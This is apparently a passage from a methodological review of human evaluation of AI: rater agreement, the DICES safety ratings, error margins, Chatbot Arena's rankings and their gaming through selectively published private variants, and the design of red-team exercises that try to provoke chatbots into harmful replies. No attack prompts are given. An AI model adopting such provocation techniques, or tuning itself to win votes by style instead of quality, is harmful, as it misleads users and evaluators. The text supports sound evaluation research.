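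If each rater had called half of the 100 outputs harmful and they had still disagreed on the same number, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters, so researchers shouldn't compare kappas from a set with many harmful outputs and a set with very few. Publishing the four counts in the table avoids this problem because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

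The counts also show whether the raters disagree because one is stricter. In the example, each rater flags three outputs that the other passes, so neither is stricter. If A flagged 5 outputs and B flagged the same 5 plus 10 more, kappa would be 0.46, but every disagreement would be over an output that B flagged and A passed. The two might rank the outputs identically and differ only in how bad an output must be before they flag it.

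Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same output that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if the labels were shuffled among the outputs. In the example, 6% of pairs differ. Of the 200 labels, 10 are "harmful", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 9.5% of the time, and alpha is also about 0.37. Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on a numerical scale it can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 1 and 2.

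### What the DICES ratings show

In most labelling work, three to five people rate each item, which is too few to study disagreement closely. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides many more ratings per item. Its conversations come from a set of 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other part, DICES-350, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed to have equal numbers of these Americans in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, so that they could compare the groups.

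In DICES-350, raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe", so even occasional careless answers can produce many wrong ratings. If a rater mistakenly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, and the mistakes are independent, about 28% of harmless conversations will be rated unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was two minutes. At that pace, rating all 350 conversations would take nearly 12 hours, so even conscientious raters probably got tired.

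*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses both parts of the dataset, describes unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. Using this sign is risky in a study of disagreement, because it would also flag people with sincere minority views. The researchers checked flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone, which reduces the risk but still relies on their judgement of what a reasonable answer is.

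Even after the removals, agreement was low. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) calculated alphas of 0.17 to 0.19 within the three age groups of DICES-350. These low values mostly reflect real disagreement, although the researchers suspect that alpha overcorrects for the larger number of "safe" labels. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". With this mix, an alpha of 0.17 means that two raters gave the same label roughly 57% of the time, compared with about 49% by chance.

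Experts and ordinary raters also disagreed. In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the ordinary raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for reasons by fitting a short set of rules to each rater's labels and comparing them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had apparently judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply, so they marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something hateful. This is an error. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The experts had called these replies safe, but the policy didn't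 clearly cover them, so the raters had a reasonable point. (The researchers had tested their method mainly on labels from language models, so the rules they found for human raters are suggestions about what people were thinking.)

All three patterns made raters stricter than the experts. But the experts were stricter in most of the disagreements, so misreading the task can't explain most of them.

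Because the experts also write the rating guidelines, their labels are good evidence of whether a reply breaks the company's rules but weaker evidence of whether it would hurt or offend people. Experts often agree with one another more than ordinary raters do. In ratings of AI-generated images described in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), an average of 4.09 out of 5 experts gave the same rating, while demographic groups of ordinary raters agreed much less with one another. This agreement doesn't show that the experts' labels are correct, because experts who share training and guidelines would agree even if the guidelines were wrong.

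### Which group differences held

In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. If so, removing either group's labels as error would discard information that a safety study needs.

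Across the whole dataset, the differences are less clear. Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members of the group agree with one another more than with outsiders. In DICES-350, neither age nor gender mattered on its own. Latine raters had a ratio of 1.14, and some combinations of ethnicity and gender showed larger effects. White men had a ratio of 1.26 and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women, with a ratio of 0.54, agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

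After a correction for testing many groups, only two results in the main analysis remained significant: the ratio for White men and the unusually high agreement between Latine women and other raters. There were only 9 White men and 12 Latine women, so another sample might give different results.

Homan and colleagues also found that ethnicity and gender mattered mainly in combination. By their estimate, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" label. Because the two analyses share many raters, the second only partly confirms the first. The effect of age in DICES is also unclear. Prabhakaran and colleagues found none, and Homan and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting fewer "safe" ratings from older raters in their text but fewer "unsafe" ratings from them in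 a chart caption.

Newer work covers more countries. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They assigned raters to cultural zones, which group countries partly by responses to the long-running World Values Survey. In a model like the one above, demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) explained on average about 5% of the variation in rater effects. Cultural zone, tested separately, also explained about 5%.

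Most differences in strictness are therefore between individuals with similar backgrounds, so recruiting a demographically balanced group won't by itself capture the range of opinion. But groups that differ little on average can still differ sharply on a few items, as they did over the lynching tree. Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that about 10% of the items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters from a particular cultural group consider them unsafe but a study that ignored culture would probably label them safe.

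Differences between demographic groups also depend on the type of content. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small groups of raters judging AI-generated images and counted the images that one demographic group would flag and the others would pass. Age made no large difference for explicit or violent images. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men. Gender alone made no clear difference in the DICES conversations, so researchers can't assume that a group difference found with one kind of output will appear with another.

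Group differences can also change which model people prefer. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once and choose between them. The study compared 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

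The researchers interpret this as a difference in preference between age groups. But participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked for different things, and a model may be better at what younger people ask for. To separate preference from topic, researchers would have to give every age group the same conversations. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found broadly consistent ratings of models from age 25 to 64 but had too few people outside that range to draw conclusions about them. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied their participants and sells access to varied groups of people, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

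### When raters share a bias

High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, because they may all make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues (2024), cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that an assertive tone biases people's ratings of AI answers and that the ratings give too little weight to factual errors. Li and colleagues (2024), also cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that people favour answers that match their own position and are less sensitive to errors.

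In the trial of management consultants, graders found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent, even wrong ones. This is also a reason to worry about fluency's effect on ratings.

A preference for longer answers is hard to interpret, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation methods, notes a bias towards longer answers in models that act as judges. To test whether people share this bias, researchers can write a short and a long version of an answer with the same facts and show each rater one of them. The same method works for tone, with a confident and a hesitant version of the same wrong answer. If raters score the confident version higher, collecting more ratings won't average out the bias.

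Asking separate questions may reduce the problem. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, the model Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and eighth for communication style, so people could separate the two to some extent. But they declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The researchers consider these qualities ambiguous. Most of the conversations, on topics people chose themselves, may also have given the models little chance to behave unsafely.

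Another shared bias arises when paid raters have a chatbot produce their ratings. This is hard to rule out for people working at home, since even Active Site's supervised trial did not fully prevent its comparison group from using AI. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem and may even improve because of it. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models disagree with one another about safety less than people do, so raters who copy a model's answers would look unusually reliable. Researchers can check for pasted text and implausibly fast reading, or have some people do the same ratings under supervision and compare the results.

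Raters can also agree because they all lack the same information. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three models and had it scored for safety from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with a chronic illness, little money and nobody to help them, the score for the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Including as many as five personal details in the user's question, so that the model could adapt its advice, did not close the gap.

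The scores came from a language model, OpenAI's o3, so they are not direct evidence about human raters. People would probably also judge some advice more harshly if they knew the reader was ill or in debt, but the size of the change could be quite different. The wording of the question also matters. Raters in *Just a strange pic* gave lower scores when asked how harmful an image was to themselves than to others. Two groups of raters may therefore seem to disagree about an output when they have different people in mind.

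### One label or all the ratings

Researchers usually reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. The best argument for this is that voting cancels out mistakes. If five raters each have an 80% chance of choosing the right label, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A filter also has to block a reply or let it through, so someone eventually has to turn a split vote into a decision. Some questions have a clear answer, such as whether the chatbot told the man with asthma to go to the emergency department. A rater who gets this wrong has probably misread the reply, so there is no reason to keep that rating.

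This argument assumes that a right label exists and that raters depart from it at random. Neither assumption fits the conversation about the lynching tree. At the rates in DICES, a majority of five White raters would call the reply unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five Black raters. Adding more raters from the same group to each panel would widen this gap, because each panel's majority would match its group's majority view more often. The majority label therefore depends on whom the researchers recruited, and readers can't tell this from the label alone.

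A majority label is also the same whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES objected to particular kinds of reply that the overall majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority labels would leave those objections out. They suggest adding the rules of minority groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group counts. But the added rules can only make a label stricter, so each new group would make the system more cautious, even if the group's objection were a chance result in a small sample, and a chatbot that is too cautious fails its users by refusing harmless requests.

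The best reason to keep the full distribution of ratings is that nobody can recover it from a majority label. Publishing each person's rating, with enough protection for their privacy, lets others calculate the majority, test a different rule for combining ratings, or check whether one group drove the result.

A 60 to 40 split between raters may come from an ambiguous output, careless raters or a moral disagreement, and the numbers look the same in each case. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences from noise. A distribution of ratings also describes only the people who took part. DICES-350 balanced its ethnic groups by design, so its 33% of "unsafe" ratings is not an estimate of what Americans in general would say. Petrova and colleagues dealt with this by reweighting their results to match census data. With only three to five raters per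 output, chance affects the split so much that it is a poor guide to wider opinion.

It makes sense for every study to keep all its ratings and summarize them in a way that fits the claim. Researchers should ask several physicians whether the chatbot's advice to the man with asthma was medically safe, then have them discuss their disagreements and settle on one label. They should also ask patients whether they find the same reply dismissive, and report how many do.

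## From individual ratings to a score with an error margin

Studies usually report an average rating, such as 3.8 out of 5 for a chatbot's answers. Different questions or different raters would have produced a different average. The error margin should allow for both, but researchers often calculate it only from how ratings vary across questions.

### The variance of an average rating

In the simplest design, every rater scores every item, where an item is a question together with the chatbot's answer. Each rating is again the overall average plus a rater effect, an item effect and a remainder, called the residual. The variance of each part measures how widely it spreads. If the items and raters are random draws from larger pools, the variance of the mean rating is

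V(mean) = V(item) / I + V(rater) / R + V(residual) / (I × R)

where I is the number of items and R the number of raters. The square root of V(mean) is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the mean.

The formula divides each variance by its number of separate draws. If five raters each score the same 500 items, the study has 500 draws of the item effect, 2,500 of the residual, and only five of the rater effect. Adding items doesn't increase the number of rater draws.

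The table uses invented variances of 0.10 for items, 0.04 for raters and 0.36 for the residual.

| Design | Item term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 5 raters | 0.00020 | 0.00800 | 0.00014 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 items, 5 raters | 0.00010 | 0.00800 | 0.00007 | 0.090 |
| 500 items, 25 raters | 0.00020 | 0.00160 | 0.00003 | 0.043 |

Raters have the smallest variance of the three, but with five raters they account for 96% of the error. Doubling the number of items therefore barely reduces the standard error, while increasing the number of raters from five to 25 cuts it by more than half.

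Researchers in educational testing call this approach generalizability theory. They estimate the variances from one set of ratings, then predict how reliable an average would be with different numbers of raters and tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essay marking. With two tasks and two raters, the predicted reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

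Rater variance differs widely between studies. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on second-language teaching, differences in strictness accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings, compared with 8% in the invented example. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) reports a rater variance of only 0.0014 and a residual variance of 2.80. However, that study had only three raters for each quality it scored, too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. Its statistical model also included only each rater's overall strictness, so a rater's preference for a particular system would have counted as residual error.

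### When the same raters score two systems

If the same people rate two systems, their strictness cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. The general difficulty of a question cancels too, if both systems answer the same questions. What remains is the variance from raters who favour one system, from questions that suit one system, and from the residual:

V(difference) = 2 × [V(system × item) / I + V(system × rater) / R + V(residual) / (I × R)]

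If each system in the example has its own panel of five raters, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13. If one panel rates both systems, and half of the item variance and all of the rater variance cancel, the standard error falls to 0.022. But if a quarter of the rater variance comes from raters favouring one system, it falls only to 0.067. Sharing raters always reduces the standard error in this example, but the size of the reduction depends on why the raters differ.

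The distinction between relative and absolute error also matters when the scores are for patients rather than AI systems. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates both. Relative error includes only effects that change how patients compare with one another, while absolute error also includes effects that raise or lower everyone's score equally. Ranking patients only requires relative error to be small, but comparing a patient with a fixed cut-off requires absolute error to be small. Likewise, harsh raters can fairly judge which of two chatbots is better and still be wrong about whether either is good enough to release.

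*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports a study in which three annotators rated eight systems and favoured different ones. All three agreed on which system was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs. The usual test, which averages the annotators' scores and compares systems across items, showed a significant difference in 19 of the pairs, but a test that treated each annotator as one observation showed none.

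This shows that the 19 significant results apply to these three annotators, and three others might well have produced a different ranking. It doesn't show that the eight systems were equally good, because a test based on three people can detect only very consistent differences.

### Why counting every rating as independent makes intervals too narrow

The five raters in the invented example produced 2,500 ratings. A researcher who treats these as independent observations adds the three variances, divides by 2,500, takes the square root and gets a standard error of 0.014 instead of the correct 0.091. The smaller standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 either side of the mean, while the correct one gives 0.18. Statisticians would widen that to about 0.25, because five raters give a poor estimate of how much raters vary.

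Clustered standard errors correct the mistake by treating related ratings as a group. To cluster by rater, a researcher in effect averages each person's ratings and measures how much the five averages differ. This gives a standard error of about 0.090, close to the correct value. Clustering by item gives only 0.019, because it accounts for several people rating the same answer but not for each person's influence on all 500 answers. Researchers therefore have to cluster by whatever contributes most of the error, or by both raters and items.

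Benchmarks without people have the same problem. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models.

A mixed-effects model estimates the item and rater effects directly. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses one with "random intercepts", which let some people be stricter and some items harder, and "random slopes", which let the difference between systems vary across people and items. Comparing systems requires the slopes, because a model with intercepts alone assumes that all raters see the same gap between the systems. That assumption was false in *Two Emojis of Difference*.

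*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulates ratings of equally good systems, so any significant difference between them is a false positive. Statistical tests that treated related ratings as independent produced too many false positives, especially when a few annotators judged everything. The paper recommends using a mixed-effects model or averaging related ratings before the test.

Accounting for raters' habits can also change how many people a study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates evaluations based on DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety ratings. With one scoring method, the best number of raters per item was 40 when the simulation ignored each person's behaviour across items, and 100 when it included that behaviour.

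*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to recommend the opposite. On a fixed budget, rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. However, this finding concerns the number of ratings per item, while the variance formula depends on the total number of participants. These numbers are equal only when every participant rates every item.

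If 50 people each rate 50 different items once, they also produce 2,500 ratings. With the invented variances, the standard error is 0.031, about a third of the error with five people and the same number of ratings. However, recruiting and training 50 people costs more. Because no two people rate the same item, researchers also can't measure agreement or tell whether an unusual rating reflects the answer or the rater. A sensible compromise is to have everyone rate a small shared set and divide the remaining items among them.

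### Preference votes and the Bradley-Terry model

Public leaderboards collect votes from far more people than a panel can include. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and is run by LMArena, now called Arena. A visitor types a message, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

A simple share of wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one number for its strength and finds the set of numbers that best explains all the votes. On the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess, the probability that A beats B is

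P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4%. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences between scores have meaning, so Chatbot Arena sets the overall level by fixing one older model at 1,114 points.

With n votes between two equally good models and no ties, the 95% margin on the win rate is about 98/√n percentage points. For 1,000 votes, that is 3.1 percentage points, or about 22 points of score. Reducing the margin to 10 points of score takes about 4,600 votes. The formula is for independent votes, so the margin it gives is too small if a few people cast many of them.

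The model also assumes that one number per system is enough, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will usually beat C. This prediction may be wrong when one system is best at code and another at conversation, or when people want different things.

### Who votes and on what prompts

Chatbot Arena's voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts. Their votes therefore measure which answers these visitors prefer to their own questions, which is useful but isn't the same as a model's general quality. Common topics have included poetry and film recommendations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) classes about a third of prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. Arena publishes separate rankings for such categories, which may be more relevant to a buyer than the overall ranking.

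The mix of prompts changes over time. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. The requests in these chats are longer and harder than those behind the older votes, and more of them involve programming. In the new votes, people favoured the reply on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for both biases. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

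These corrections are sensible, but they also mean that a model's score can change when nothing about the model has.

### Private testing and selective disclosure

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Chatbot Arena's procedures favoured a few large companies. They combined data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

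"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports as its main finding that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the variants are identical, because the winner probably had good luck. With 27 identical variants and 1,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 22 points too high.

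Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator, LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result is exploiting that noise.

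LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive. The simple calculation for identical variants gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Their simulated variants also differed in actual quality, by an amount LMArena calls arbitrary.

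If a model's variants do differ, publishing the best one isn't a statistical error, because it does win more votes. LMArena defended the practice in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying it helps models suit "millions of people's preferences". Whether this is good depends on what earns votes. People tend to favour a confident tone, so a company that selects for votes may select for style.

With private testing, the model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one that people can use. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned for human preference. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and it promised to add the public version (quoted in Willison, 2025).

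Singh and colleagues also object to unequal access to data. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. This matters because companies can train on the prompts they receive. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Chatbot Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has an AI judge answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't establish a gain in human votes. It also denied favouring anyone, saying that any developer may submit as many variants as there is capacity to test. But this policy mainly helps companies that can afford to make many variants.

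### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants before release. Arena gives developers the results privately, and they may withdraw an unreleased model before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban withdrawing scores and to set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena did neither, though it now keeps a public list of the models it retires, as they had also asked.

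As its main safeguard, Arena labels the score of any model it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until "enough" new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed a more exact but narrower rule, which required 2,000 new votes and applied only to companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel.

New votes reduce the bias. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 1,000 that favored a model by chance, a 22-point excess in the model's score falls to about 7 points. Using only the new votes would remove the excess. Publishing the number of variants would also let readers estimate the bias.

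An earlier version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, contained most of the same provisions. It also let developers choose the system prompt for a public model, an option the current version does not mention. System prompts can matter a great deal, as in the trial where changing only the system prompt affected how many people felt prepared for a doctor's visit.

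### Rankings that change when a few votes disappear

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied how few votes they could remove to change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms any change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change first place.

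| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two leading models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. One version lost both decisive votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have unusual influence because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

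This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never matter. It also requires the leaders to be nearly tied, and the obvious remedy is to report a tie. Chatbot Arena publishes rankings based on confidence intervals, but Huang and colleagues found that these could also be fragile. In some of the arenas they tested, a model stopped being the sole leader once a small share of votes was removed.

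They suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. Another reason may be that it has only six models, with larger gaps between them. In the same study, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed a basketball ranking, so this kind of fragility isn't limited to AI or to careless voters.

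### HUMAINE and recruited voters

Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard also uses pairwise votes, but Prolific recruits and pays the voters. This is the study by Petrova and colleagues in which models' ranks shifted with voters' age. It set targets for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. Software warned people who made little effort and removed those who received three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

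HUMAINE extends the Bradley-Terry model by adjusting each AI model's strength for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. It then weights these adjustments by each group's share of the census population. To see why this matters, suppose that model A beats model B 60% of the time among younger people and 45% among older people. A sample with equal numbers of each gives A a win rate of 52.5%. If older people make up 70% of the population, the weighted rate is 49.5%, and B is slightly ahead. (These figures are invented.)

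In the published ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Including this uncertainty makes the results more useful than ranks alone. The ranking still measures preference, though, and the same model ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of benchmarks.

The study reports 119,890 judgements from 23,404 people, but each conversation produced five judgements, so there were only about 24,000 conversations. Judgements about the same conversation are closely related and shouldn't count as independent, so the study has less evidence than the total suggests. But because so many people each contributed so few judgements, a few strict or eccentric raters can hardly affect the result.

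Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that researchers measured. A 60-year-old who does paid online studies may be more comfortable with technology than most people of that age, and census weights can't fix this. HUMAINE adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference that appears only in a particular combination of these traits. It also didn't balance its groups by gender or education.

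Chatbot Arena covers more countries than HUMAINE and adds new models within days, and its unpaid visitors ask about things they want to know. HUMAINE is the better guide to what British and American adults prefer, because anyone using its results can at least say whom the votes represent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that groups of voters disagree substantially in Chatbot Arena's data too, so the overall winner there also depends on who votes.

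## How red-team exercises are designed

A red team's findings depend on who takes part and what they try. Red teamers look for failures instead of sampling ordinary use, so the organisers' choices largely decide where they look. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises publicly described by their organisers and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what to attack, whom to recruit, how much access to give recruits or what to do with the results. People searched for failures by hand in only 20 of the papers.

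### Whom the red team imitates

An exercise needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with the system, how, and with what resources. The red team for the medical-advice chatbot would need different testers depending on whether it imitates someone who wants dangerous information about drugs, a thief who wants other patients' records, or the man with asthma, who means no harm but describes his symptoms badly.

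*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with 26 people involved in red teaming and observations of three public events. One interviewee thought customers who bought an expensive medical system were unlikely to use it to produce swear words. He worried more about wrong advice, which takes medical experts to spot. He also said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users", because red teamers act like adversaries.

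Researchers also make different assumptions about an attacker's resources. In some of the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, the attacker can only type messages to the model, while in others the attacker can tamper with its training data or run heavy computations to find a weakness. A system may withstand the first kind of attacker and fail against the second, so a claim that a system was red-teamed means little without a description of the attacker.

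Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes a team that uses a common scheme to describe threats and imitates real-world attacks on complete products, not just on models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a still broader approach, on the grounds that current exercises concentrate on technical weaknesses in models, whereas red teaming began as a way to question whether a whole plan was sound. For the medical chatbot, a team in that older tradition might ask whether anyone at the company reads patients' complaints about bad advice.

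### Anthropic's crowd study

The best-documented early exercise, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), used 324 paid American crowd workers, mostly recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Anthropic asked them to talk with an AI assistant about topics of their choice and "make the AI behave badly". After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to get a bad reply. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned participants to models of three sizes with four kinds of safety treatment, and participants didn't know which model they had.

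The participants made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging some 620 each, while the others averaged 28. Some people were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. Adjusting for both differences did not significantly change the comparison between models, but it cannot make up for attacks that these 50 people did not think of.

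Most workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which encouraged quantity, and some reused a template with a word or two changed. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had learned from code and could write it. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found successful kinds of attack that the workers' data did not contain.

Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the attacks. Fleiss's kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 when the attacker's own rating was included, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, it rose to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some of this disagreement came from the design. Given the disagreement, the 35% figure would have been different with other judges.

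### Assigning the areas of attack

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red teamers in January 2024. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements: the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the person's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. The researchers paid the red teamers for their time, so rushing earned them nothing extra.

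To see what each approach had covered, Weidinger and colleagues took samples of up to 4,000 conversations from STAR, the Anthropic study and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and sorted them by subject. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because the model misbehaved. The percentages below come from their counts, with related subjects combined.

| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
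|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, racism and hatred of groups | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Crime, malicious acts, drugs and explosives | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

STAR's participants attacked the areas their instructions specified, while Anthropic's tended towards attacks about crime. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions do not produce broader coverage than detailed ones. That is plausible, but the three exercises also differed in their models, participants and rewards, and nobody ran an experiment that varied only the instructions.

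The last row is more worrying, because almost a third of the conversations that real users flagged were about advice or recommendations, and none of the red teams spent more than about 1% of its effort there. Part of the gap may come from the sorting method, which could have grouped conversations by the models' style as well as by subject. Even so, a company that tested its medical chatbot in any of these three ways would have learned little about ordinary requests for advice.

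Randomly assigning the target group revealed a pattern that an open search could easily have missed. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it reproduced stereotypes about some groups of women of colour more readily than about white men. Finding this pattern takes a reasonable number of attacks on every combination of race and gender, and people are unlikely to cover them all if they choose their own targets.

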